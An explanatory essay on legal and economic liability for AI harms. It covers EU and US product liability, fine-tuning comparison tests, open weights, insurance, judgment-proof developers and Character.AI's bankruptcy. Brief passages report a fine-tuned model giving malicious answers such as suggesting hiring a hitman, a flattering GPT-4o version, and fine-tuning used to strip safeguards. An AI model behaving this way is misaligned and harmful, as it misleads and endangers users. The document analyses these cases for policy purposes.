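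The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to making the source of the failure irrelevant to the patient's claim. A manufacturer is liable for defective components it builds into its product, so the patient could claim from the supplier without proving whether the original model or the fine-tuning caused the defect. The developer is liable too if its model made the product defective, and the patient could then recover the full loss from either firm. The firm that paid could seek reimbursement from the other under national law. The hospital's liability for the doctor's mistake would depend mainly on national law.

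The directive's treatment of the rest of the chain is less clear. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, and gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. A cloud host's service might qualify, but a collection of training text sold by another company probably would not, since the directive excludes information from its definition of a product.

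### Why the firms still have to find the source

A court can compensate the patient without knowing the source of the failure, but it can't give each firm the right incentive without knowing it. In the five-source example, a $1m precaution for fine-tuning reduced expected harm by $2m. Suppose only a separate fine-tuner can now take that precaution. If the fine-tuner pays a fixed 40% of any loss, the precaution costs $1m but reduces its expected liability by only $800,000, so the firm doesn't take it. If the fine-tuner instead pays in full for failures that began in fine-tuning, its expected liability falls by $2m, so it takes the precaution.

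The fine-tuner will take the precaution as long as it expects courts to trace more than half of its failures back to it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work to argue that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to spend too little on prevention. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step may be liable for it, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The doctor who approved the overdose could easily end up in the supervisor's position.

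### The 2023 liability matrix

Kretschmer and colleagues proposed a way to divide liability between developers and deployers in advance, based partly on whether deployment is one-shot or continuous. In one-shot deployment, a system learns its task and then needs little updating, while in continuous deployment it keeps changing as it takes in new data and user feedback.

Who pays also depends on the kind of data problem. An exogenous problem arises independently of what the developer or users do, for example because the world has changed since training. An endogenous problem comes from people's behaviour, such as an attempt to manipulate the system. Kretschmer and colleagues also class a problem as endogenous when a firm fails to invest in good data because it faces little competition.

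| Data problem | One-shot deployment | Continuous deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Endogenous | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

Their example of one-shot deployment is a camera system that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes the layout of its plates, the problem is exogenous and the developer must supply an updated system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the problem is endogenous and the car park's operator bears the loss, because it is responsible for guarding against such tricks.

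The example for continuous deployment is Bing AI, a chatbot that Microsoft deployed using a model developed by OpenAI. If the chatbot performs badly in a language that is rare in standard training datasets, the problem is exogenous and the developer is liable. If users feed it biased data to distort its answers, both firms are liable, because what users do in the deployer's product can feed back into the developer's model.

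Kretschmer and colleagues support joint liability here for a practical reason. The firm that deals with the user may be technically unable to correct a bad answer, and the developer can't retrain its model after every complaint, so both firms must cooperate to fix a problem quickly. They would not make developers pay for everything, because large firms can carry legal risk more easily than small ones, and developers might avoid new applications in favour of those where someone else is liable.

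The matrix is clear about who is liable only after someone has located the problem. In the hospital example, the developer would be liable if the recommended dose had changed after training, and the developer and deployer would share liability if someone had planted false dosing advice online. But no cell clearly fits if the supplier's fine-tuning records contained misplaced decimal points. A careless mistake by a firm in the chain is neither an outside event nor an attempt to manipulate the system, and the matrix has no separate place for fine-tuners. Nor does any cell clearly fit a compiler fault like the one that affected Claude, which isn't a data problem.

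Telling the two kinds of data problem apart matters less for chatbots than for number-plate readers. Under continuous deployment, the developer is liable for both kinds, so a victim could sue the developer and leave the firms to argue about the developer's share. With the car park's number-plate reader, a victim who misjudged the kind of problem would sue the wrong firm.

But a rule that always makes the developer pay and sometimes makes the deployer contribute has the incentive problem described above. A hospital would owe nothing under the matrix even if it knew the recommended dose had changed and kept using the old model.

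### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that only needs to identify which firm is responsible. Investigators give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modification must be the cause and only the fine-tuner is liable. If the original does produce it, the developer is liable. If both contributed, for instance because fine-tuning made an existing tendency worse, they may be jointly and severally liable.

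Suppose the original model misplaces the decimal point in 30 of 10,000 medication orders and the fine-tuned model in 90. A court could reasonably start by assigning a third of the responsibility to the developer. It would not need to know whether the developer's share of the errors came from the training text or a reward signal. This keeps much of liability's advantage over regulation, because each firm is still free to find and fix the fault in its own work.

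If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, the test would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The test also requires the original model, and developers regularly update and withdraw models. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary archive of original models. If a developer had not deposited a copy, a new law could then presume that the original model was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. Even an archived copy might not reproduce a failure caused by a fault in the chips or software that ran the model at the time.

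A more basic difficulty is that the firm whose work triggered a failure isn't always the one that could have prevented it most cheaply. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the malicious answers appeared only after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the comparison would put all the blame on the fine-tuner. Yet a small firm that used flawed code by accident could hardly have expected its model to suggest hiring a hitman. The developer may have seen similar effects in other customers' models and could have warned about them. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for this, since they would still hold a developer liable for failing to warn adequately about known limitations.

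### When a fine-tuner counts as the manufacturer

Under the EU directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The directive relies on product safety law to define a substantial modification. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard.

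Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act to decide who counts as a manufacturer, so that any firm with a developer's duties under the Act would qualify. The Commission's AI Office proposed that a fine-tuner should have those duties only if it uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Very few fine-tuners would reach that threshold. Hacker and Holweg would keep it but add a check for serious new risks, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

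A firm below the threshold can still be liable under ordinary national law. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company connects a model to out-of-date maintenance manuals and a worker is hurt. The company has not changed the model, so it would not usually count as the model's new manufacturer, but it would be liable for carelessly building the system around the model.

A firm that counts as a manufacturer because of its modification can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a van with a new engine and faulty original brakes. It is hard to apply to a language model, since training on code can change what the model says about unrelated subjects such as marriage. The hospital's supplier probably couldn't use the defence anyway. If it sells a complete system under its own name, it is that system's manufacturer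 and is liable for the components it chose.

The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers arguably does so. If a court agreed, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the defect appeared only after the customer's changes.

### Makers of sound components

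American law gives more protection to a company that supplies a sound component. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a man who had served on a US Navy warship and died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves. The asbestos came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating a dangerous combination of the products.

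A developer could rely on this reasoning if its model handled doses correctly until the supplier fine-tuned it. The defence would be much weaker if the original model already misplaced decimal points, or if the developer's engineers had helped to design the hospital product. The same court refused to protect suppliers in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties*, four years after *O'Neil*, where their metals and other materials had allegedly injured a foundry worker who used them as intended. A patient who received a wrong dose because of an error in the original model would be in much the same position as the foundry worker.

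The EU directive has a similar defence, but the developer must prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

One argument for protecting developers is that they can't insure against every downstream use. Insurers set their prices based on what a firm does. The hospital's supplier knows that it sells medical software and can buy cover for it, whereas the developer may not know that anyone uses its model to draft medication orders. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to do their work itself.

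The insurance argument is strongest for models that anyone can download. A developer that sells access through its own servers can ask customers what they are building, charge hospitals more, or refuse to serve them. Protecting developers from liability also has a drawback, because some safeguards work best in the original model. Hacker and Holweg note that one developer can often fix a problem that a thousand downstream firms would otherwise have to handle separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable when done in the model itself than in every product built on it.

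### Open weights and deliberate misuse

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. They can't then withdraw the model, correct copies people already have, or see what users do. Someone who wants to misuse the model can also fine-tune it to remove its safeguards.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act relaxes some duties for open models because the developer has given up control over their use, and that this shifts the burden to whoever deploys them. Kretschmer and colleagues would also place liability first on the deployer who adapts an open model. They expect openness to improve security because outside programmers have often found and fixed flaws in open software quickly, but they acknowledge that little evidence compares open and closed software. Kahn warns that strict liability could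 curtail open-source AI. If a developer had to pay for harm caused by users of its model, and earned nothing from most of them, it would have particular reason to stop releasing the model.

The main argument for holding the developer liable is that it chose to give up control of the model. No one can reasonably expect the developer to monitor copies on other people's computers, but a court can still ask whether it was careless to publish the model at all. Holding the developer liable for the release may also be the victim's only realistic way to get compensation, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model may be impossible to identify or unable to pay, and there may be no deployer.

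This argument is stronger for a model that gives attackers substantially new abilities than for one that repeats what they could find in a library. It is weaker if an equally capable open model already existed, because withholding another would have prevented little harm.

Deliberate misuse creates a similar dispute for models that developers keep on their own servers. Suppose a criminal uses a model in an attack that causes $100m of damage. A $1m safeguard would have cut the chance of such an attack by two percentage points, which makes it worth $2m to society. A jury assigns 95% of the fault to the criminal, who has no money, and 5% to the developer. Under several liability, a developer that expects this verdict would save only $100,000 in expected damages, so it wouldn't add the safeguard. Under joint and several liability, it would save $2m and add it.

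Strict liability would also make the developer pay for attacks that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped, which might lead it to withhold a useful model. Negligence combined with joint and several liability works better in this example, because the developer pays for all the harm from the attack if it carelessly omitted the safeguard and nothing if it was careful. For open weights, though, there may be no comparable safeguard, and the court must then decide whether releasing the model was reasonable.

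A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, but American courts generally hold that it doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Hacker and Holweg also cite a 1995 Ohio case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which the court said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect, although manufacturers are not responsible for every misuse. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes reducing the developer's liability and increasing that of the deployer or user if someone downstream has deliberately removed the safeguards.

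Under the EU directive, a criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim must still show that the product was defective. That assessment covers foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and a planned cyberattack is hard to fit into that description.

The directive excludes non-commercial open-source models. If the hospital's supplier had built its product on one, the supplier, rather than the model's author, would be liable for the model's defects. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might find it harder to argue that the release was non-commercial.

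### Contracts that pass liability down the chain

Firms can use contracts to change who finally pays. A developer might require the hospital's supplier to indemnify (reimburse) it for any claims over the medical product. Nguyen and colleagues regard the division of losses between a developer and a deployer as mainly a matter for contract, since both are usually companies that can negotiate.

Having the supplier indemnify the developer can improve safety if the supplier is better able to prevent the harm. The supplier knows which drugs the hospital uses and can test the doses. But a developer that passes on every loss has little financial reason to fix misplaced decimal points in the original model. A supplier that knew about this flaw would demand a lower price for the model in return for taking on the risk, but it may not know. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software providers have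 sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users have no practical control over the risk.

An indemnity also protects a developer only to the extent that the firm giving it can pay. In the hospital example, if the supplier is insolvent, joint and several liability leaves the developer paying $750,000 despite any indemnity. This gives the developer a reason to check its customers' finances or to make the model safer itself.

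The EU directive forbids contracts that reduce a firm's liability to the injured person, but firms can still agree among themselves who reimburses whom. It allows a manufacturer to give up its right to reimbursement from a small company whose defective software it used. This may help a start-up sell its model to a larger firm, though the start-up remains liable to the victim. Kretschmer and colleagues would go further for continuously deployed AI by making developers and deployers share a duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly, which developers could not pass down the supply chain by contract.

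A law the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026 directly restricts indemnities, but only for discrimination claims over important automated decisions, such as those about jobs. Under the law, a contract generally can't make one firm cover damages that result from the other's own acts or omissions. Courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer, and the law creates no new joint and several liability. According to Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then.

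Colorado's law also protects a developer when a deployer uses the developer's system in a way that the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. This is reasonable if an employer misuses a system built for something else. But it also rewards developers for describing the intended uses of a versatile product as narrowly as possible. Developers have less to gain from such wording under the EU directive, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

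## What if the damage is larger than the developer can pay?

Dividing a loss among several firms helps the victim only if at least one of them can pay. Shavell listed inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. It matters particularly for foundation models because millions of people may use the same one, and a single fault could injure many of them at once. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Victims of such a firm receive only part of their compensation, and the firm has less reason to take care.

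### How limited assets weaken care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm it might cause, h. The firm minimises x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of harm. It acts as though the harm were only y, so it doesn't minimise its spending on care plus the full expected harm, x + p(x)h. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Firms with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth.

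Because a firm can lose no more than its assets, it may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

In the five-source example, the $1m precaution for fine-tuning cuts the risk of failure by two percentage points, so a developer with more than $50m to lose will buy it. The same precaution for any other source cuts the risk by only an eighth of a point, so the developer will buy it only if it has more than $800m to lose. Suppose a failure would cost $10bn and the developer has $500m. It will buy only the fine-tuning precaution, and the expected cost to society will be $301m. A regulator that knew nothing about the source would mandate all five precautions, and the expected cost would be $255m. The regulator gets the better result despite knowing less, because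 the developer has too little to lose to buy the other four precautions.

### A $200bn harm and a $5bn developer

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5bn in assets whose model could cause a catastrophe costing $200bn. The developer can choose one of three safety regimes or do nothing. The costs and risks below are Ramakrishnan's, and the last two columns are calculations from them.

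| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Strict liability gets the developer to do something, but far too little.

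Ramakrishnan argues, as Shavell also found, that negligence works better than strict liability when the damage is larger than the developer can pay. A developer that takes enough care owes nothing under negligence, even if a catastrophe happens, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes it less likely that the developer will lose everything. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes.

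The figures support this for the advanced regime only. If courts require the advanced regime, complying costs $50m. The cheapest way to break the rule is to adopt the basic regime and risk a 1% chance of losing $5bn, for a total expected cost of $60m, so the developer complies. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200m and breaking the rule still costs $60m, so the developer goes back to the basic regime and society's expected cost is again $2.01bn. A court that correctly identified the best level of care and required it would therefore get a worse result than one that required less.

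No liability rule that collects only after the catastrophe can induce this developer to adopt the comprehensive regime. Even if the developer takes no precautions, it expects to lose only $100m, half the cost of the regime.

The incentive to adopt the advanced regime is also easily lost. If the developer thinks a jury might find even that regime careless, it has to add the risk of losing its assets to the regime's cost. The advanced regime is then cheaper than the basic one only if the developer is more than 60% confident that the jury would accept it. That confidence may be hard to reach when nobody knows where the model will fail, because nobody can be sure which precautions a jury will expect. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would keep some of the incentive, since a developer could still escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care.

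Ramakrishnan also makes an argument that doesn't depend on these figures. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that better testing offers some protection against insolvency. The lawyer can't say this under strict liability, so lawyers and compliance staff may have less influence over the decision. This is plausible, though Ramakrishnan offers it as reasoning about how companies work, not as a measured effect.

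Neither rule would compensate the victims for much of their loss. Under strict liability they would share $5bn, or 2.5 cents for each dollar of loss. Under negligence they would receive nothing if the developer had complied. A compliant developer would also release the model whenever it expected to earn more than the $50m cost of the advanced regime, even though the release would still impose $1bn of expected harm on other people.

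### What higher valuations change

The largest AI developers are now worth far more than $5bn. In the example, a strictly liable developer would choose the advanced regime once it had more than $8bn to lose, and the comprehensive regime once it had more than $37.5bn to lose. If courts required the comprehensive regime under negligence, the developer would comply once it had more than $30bn to lose. Either rule therefore produces the best outcome for a company that could lose $40bn, so negligence no longer has the advantage Ramakrishnan claims for it.

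Strict liability can fail to encourage caution when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1tn in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1tn in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5tn. Strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would take everything it has.

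A company's market value is also a poor guide to what it could pay, because the share price reflects the profits investors expect in future. A developer can raise cash by selling new shares, but few people would want them just after its model had caused a catastrophe, when researchers could leave, customers could cancel, and a government might order the model offline. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would collect before the victims did, and shareholders generally owe nothing beyond what they have invested.

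A developer's market value still matters for deterrence, because shareholders who could lose $500bn want to avoid that loss even if none of the money would reach the victims. But much of that value would disappear after a catastrophe even if nobody sued, so liability creates only part of this incentive.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a chatbot company, shows how far a valuation can fall. It was valued at $1bn after raising $150m, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), which carries a CNN report. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale. It listed between $50m and $100m in assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50m.

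Character.ai announced the outcome of an auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32m for the platform, and Disney bid $20m, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Only $24.7m of the bid for the platform is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids total about 5% of the earlier valuation. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the bids.

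Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company had agreed earlier in 2026 to settle five of the families' cases. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. Computing cost the company $10m a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8m to $9m a month.

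A company with those finances might well have failed without any lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that liability bankrupts developers and better evidence that a company with little to lose can own a widely used chatbot. The News International reports roughly 21 million American accounts. If the chatbot had injured one in a thousand of those users, the two winning bids would have come to about $2,500 per injured user, before any other creditor was paid.

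Bankruptcy also affects people who haven't yet sued. Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would keep the chatbots running but would generally be protected from claims over past harm, so victims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, along with other creditors.

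Part of the money from Character.AI's bankruptcy sale would come from selling its models. State attorneys general have asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with models trained on it. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, and cites earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The company says the sale will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. If a court ordered a bankrupt developer to destroy a harmful model, there might be much less money to compensate the people the model had harmed.

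### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. A model that could cause a catastrophe may first cause smaller accidents of a similar kind, whose damages the developer can afford to pay. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in those cases to reflect the much larger harm that the developer risked and could not have paid for.

Suppose that in Ramakrishnan's example a $20m accident is 50 times as likely as the catastrophe, whichever regime the developer chooses. With the basic regime, the chance of a small accident is then 50%. A catastrophe would leave $195bn of harm unpaid, so the court divides that by 50 and adds punitive damages of $3.9bn to each small accident. The developer can pay this out of its $5bn. Its expected cost is now about $2.02bn with the basic regime, $1.06bn with the advanced regime and $401m with the comprehensive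 regime, so it chooses the comprehensive one. (This ignores the chance that one developer has both kinds of accident and can't pay for the second in full.)

The calculation depends on the number 50, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. The court must also decide whether the small accident is evidence of the large risk, which again raises the question of what caused the failure. For instance, a chatbot's bad advice about salt is little evidence that the same model might help someone build a biological weapon. Some catastrophes may also happen without any smaller accident first.

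American law is another obstacle. It usually allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would relax. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards would be constitutional if the punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation. In the example they are 195 times. Four years later, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's proposal is somewhat different because it concerns harm that has not yet happened to anyone, but a developer would cite both decisions in an appeal.

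### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could provide money that the developer doesn't have, but in Shavell's model judgment-proof firms tend to buy too little of it because part of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, that part is seven-tenths of the premium. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer's own expected loss under the basic regime is $50m, but a fair premium for the full $200bn would be $2bn, so no developer would buy the cover voluntarily.

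A government could require the developer to have full insurance cover before releasing the model. If the insurer can observe the developer's safety regime and adjust the premium accordingly, the developer pays $2.01bn in total with the basic regime and $400m with the comprehensive one. It therefore chooses the comprehensive regime and cancels the release if it expects to earn less than $400m.

Compulsory insurance can make matters worse if the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is. The premium is then the same however careful the developer is, so taking care saves it nothing. Shavell's example is an insurer that can't tell how well a company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An insurer could check whether an AI developer had run a particular test, but it would struggle to judge how seriously the staff took the results. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI overruled its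 expert testers.

### How insurers have responded to AI

Insurance for losses anywhere near $200bn is not available. OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the trade publication Carrier Management (2025). One source said the true figure was much lower, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the company's potential losses from lawsuits. Even $300m would pay for 0.15% of a $200bn catastrophe.

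OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn settlement. Such a reserve makes it more likely that cash will be there when victims need it. But unlike insurance, it doesn't increase the total a company can pay.

Insurers have also been removing AI from ordinary business policies. Tom's Hardware reports that WR Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was only a small part of the product. AIG also sought permission for exclusions, but told regulators it had no immediate plans to use them. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators to approve exclusions. Regulators approved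 more than 80% of the requests for exclusions, and the first took effect in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for the American industry, has also introduced optional clauses for generative AI that deal with bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes insurers for excluding AI, which it calls "regulating by withdrawal". It says they could instead set standards that businesses must meet to get cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, also calls for insurers to promote better risk management.

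These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as the hospital with the faulty medication software, but they also affect the developers of the underlying models indirectly. A business without insurance is less likely to be able to pay its share of the loss, and under joint and several liability that share may then fall on the developer.

### Why the risk is hard to price

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims for similar risks. They lack reliable data on AI incidents, as EconoFact notes, and a new version of a model can make the existing data out of date. Mosaic, an insurer that covers some software with AI features, refuses to insure language models such as ChatGPT and told the Financial Times that their outputs are "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware.

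An insurer could cover a model without knowing which part will fail if it had enough records of past failures. Car insurers can't predict what will cause a particular crash, but they can use millions of past crashes to estimate how many there will be. Without such records, an insurer has to reason from how the model works, which requires knowing how likely the data, the training or the chips are to fail. Neither insurers nor regulators know this, and without insurance the largest claims may go unpaid.

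Correlated losses are a separate problem that better data would not remove. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $1m loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10m, and the chance of paying more than $20m is well under 1%. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. The expected loss is $10m either way, but in the second case the insurer needs $1bn available at all times. Simultaneous failure is realistic for a foundation model, since the faults in Claude and the flattering version of GPT-4o reached large numbers of users within days.

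PYMNTS reports that start-ups have begun selling cover that the large insurers avoid. They may be able to price cover for narrow products, such as a customer-service bot with a fixed set of tasks. But they face the same risk of correlated losses if many of their customers rely on the same few models.

### Minimum assets and pooled funds

A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of insurance. In Ramakrishnan's example, a minimum of $40bn would lead even a strictly liable developer to choose the comprehensive regime. The developer would be risking its own money, so nobody would need to observe how careful it was. But this rule would keep a small developer with an excellent safety record out of the market and let in a rich, careless one. A minimum that increased with the harm a model could plausibly cause would be fairer, but someone would have to estimate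 that harm in advance.

Nuclear law combines insurance with a shared fund. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, the operator of a large nuclear plant must have $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166m per reactor, which raises the total to about $16bn. The Act caps liability at roughly that level and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. Under the main international nuclear conventions, the operator is strictly liable whichever supplier's part failed. A similar rule for foundation models would let victims claim from one company without tracing the fault through its suppliers.

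A pool would pay victims more, but wouldn't by itself make the developer more careful. Suppose ten developers, each with $5bn, agreed to contribute everything they had after a catastrophe. The victims of a $200bn disaster would receive $50bn instead of $5bn. But the developer that caused it would still lose only its own $5bn, so it would still choose the basic regime.

Members of a pool have a reason to watch each other, since they all pay for one member's mistake. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. AI developers compete more directly than power stations and might not want rivals examining their training methods. There are also fewer of them, and because most commercial language models share the same basic architecture, one flaw could bankrupt several members at once.

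Governments may have to pay the rest. Japanese law placed no limit on the liability of TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, but after the 2011 disaster the company needed state support to compensate the victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money, but the directive doesn't make developers contribute to them.

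### Harm that no payment can repair

Money can't compensate someone who has died, but a court can still deter fatal accidents by ordering the developer to pay the family a large enough sum. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, it values preventing one death at more than $13m. If courts award families much less than this, even a developer that can pay every claim will spend too little on preventing deaths.

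At $13m per life, an engineered pandemic that killed 20 million people would cause $260tn of harm, far more than the world economy produces in a year. No insurer, pool or government could pay that. Punitive damages for smaller accidents could still discourage a developer from taking such a risk, but only if a smaller accident happened first and a court recognised it as a warning of the larger risk.

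In the worst case, there might be no court to hear the claim and few people left to bring it. A developer's staff and owners would have reason to prevent such a disaster because they would be among its victims, but the prospect of paying damages would give them no additional reason.

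## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers safer, more secretive or too cautious?

Most accidents involving AI will be far from catastrophic, and a large developer could pay for them. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm that can pay and expects to be sued spends the right amount on care. A real firm might instead hide evidence of danger or stop offering something useful. Foundation models are too new for anyone to know which response is most common, so most of the evidence is about doctors, carmakers, chemical companies and vaccine makers.

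### Evidence from hospitals, aircraft and cars

American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, so researchers can compare patients under different rules. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Patient safety gradually worsened in those states' hospitals compared with hospitals elsewhere. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no such decline after states capped damages, but they did find signs that care improved where states began holding doctors to a higher standard.

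Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, although their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, estimated that this bar on lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care doctors give under the threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to protect the doctor more than the patient.

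Insurance may explain why the size of damages has no clear effect. Jacob and Shapira note in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that doctors rarely pay damages out of their own pockets. AI developers can insure only a small part of their potential losses, so damages should affect them more directly. But medicine has established standards of care that a court can enforce or a state can raise, while nobody has yet settled what a reasonable developer does when training a language model.

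The evidence on product liability is older and weaker. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, reviews several studies from the 1970s to the early 1990s. In one, George Priest compared the growth of product lawsuits with the rate of product injuries that needed emergency treatment and found no discernible effect. But the injury figures included accidents with products that were not defective, so they could have hidden a fall in injuries from defective ones. John Graham found no effect of liability on deaths in passenger cars, but he measured liability by counting published court opinions, which leaves out the many cases that settle.

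Executives report a larger effect. In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large American companies, more than half said liability had led their companies to add safety features, and about a fifth said it had led their companies to decide against introducing new products. Geistfeld considers this survey the most reliable of its kind because its response rate was high. However, the executives' answers can't show whether fewer people were hurt.

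Liability can also affect how careful victims are. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident once they passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. This fits Shavell's analysis, in which victims who expect full compensation have no financial reason to be careful unless the law denies damages to those who are careless. The effect is probably smaller for chatbots, because users, unlike pilots, often can't recognize the danger.

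Some companies respond to liability by leaving dangerous work to smaller companies, which have few assets to lose. Geistfeld cites a study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that rising liability appeared to have increased the number of small companies in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. Small companies can't afford to train a leading foundation model, but a developer could leave the riskiest applications to small deployers.

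A developer that has already caused a disaster might become less careful, which Ramakrishnan calls "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a developer has $5bn and expects to lose a $10bn lawsuit. A second accident would cost it almost nothing more, but a risky new model might earn enough to save the company. The danger is greatest among developers already racing to build more powerful systems.

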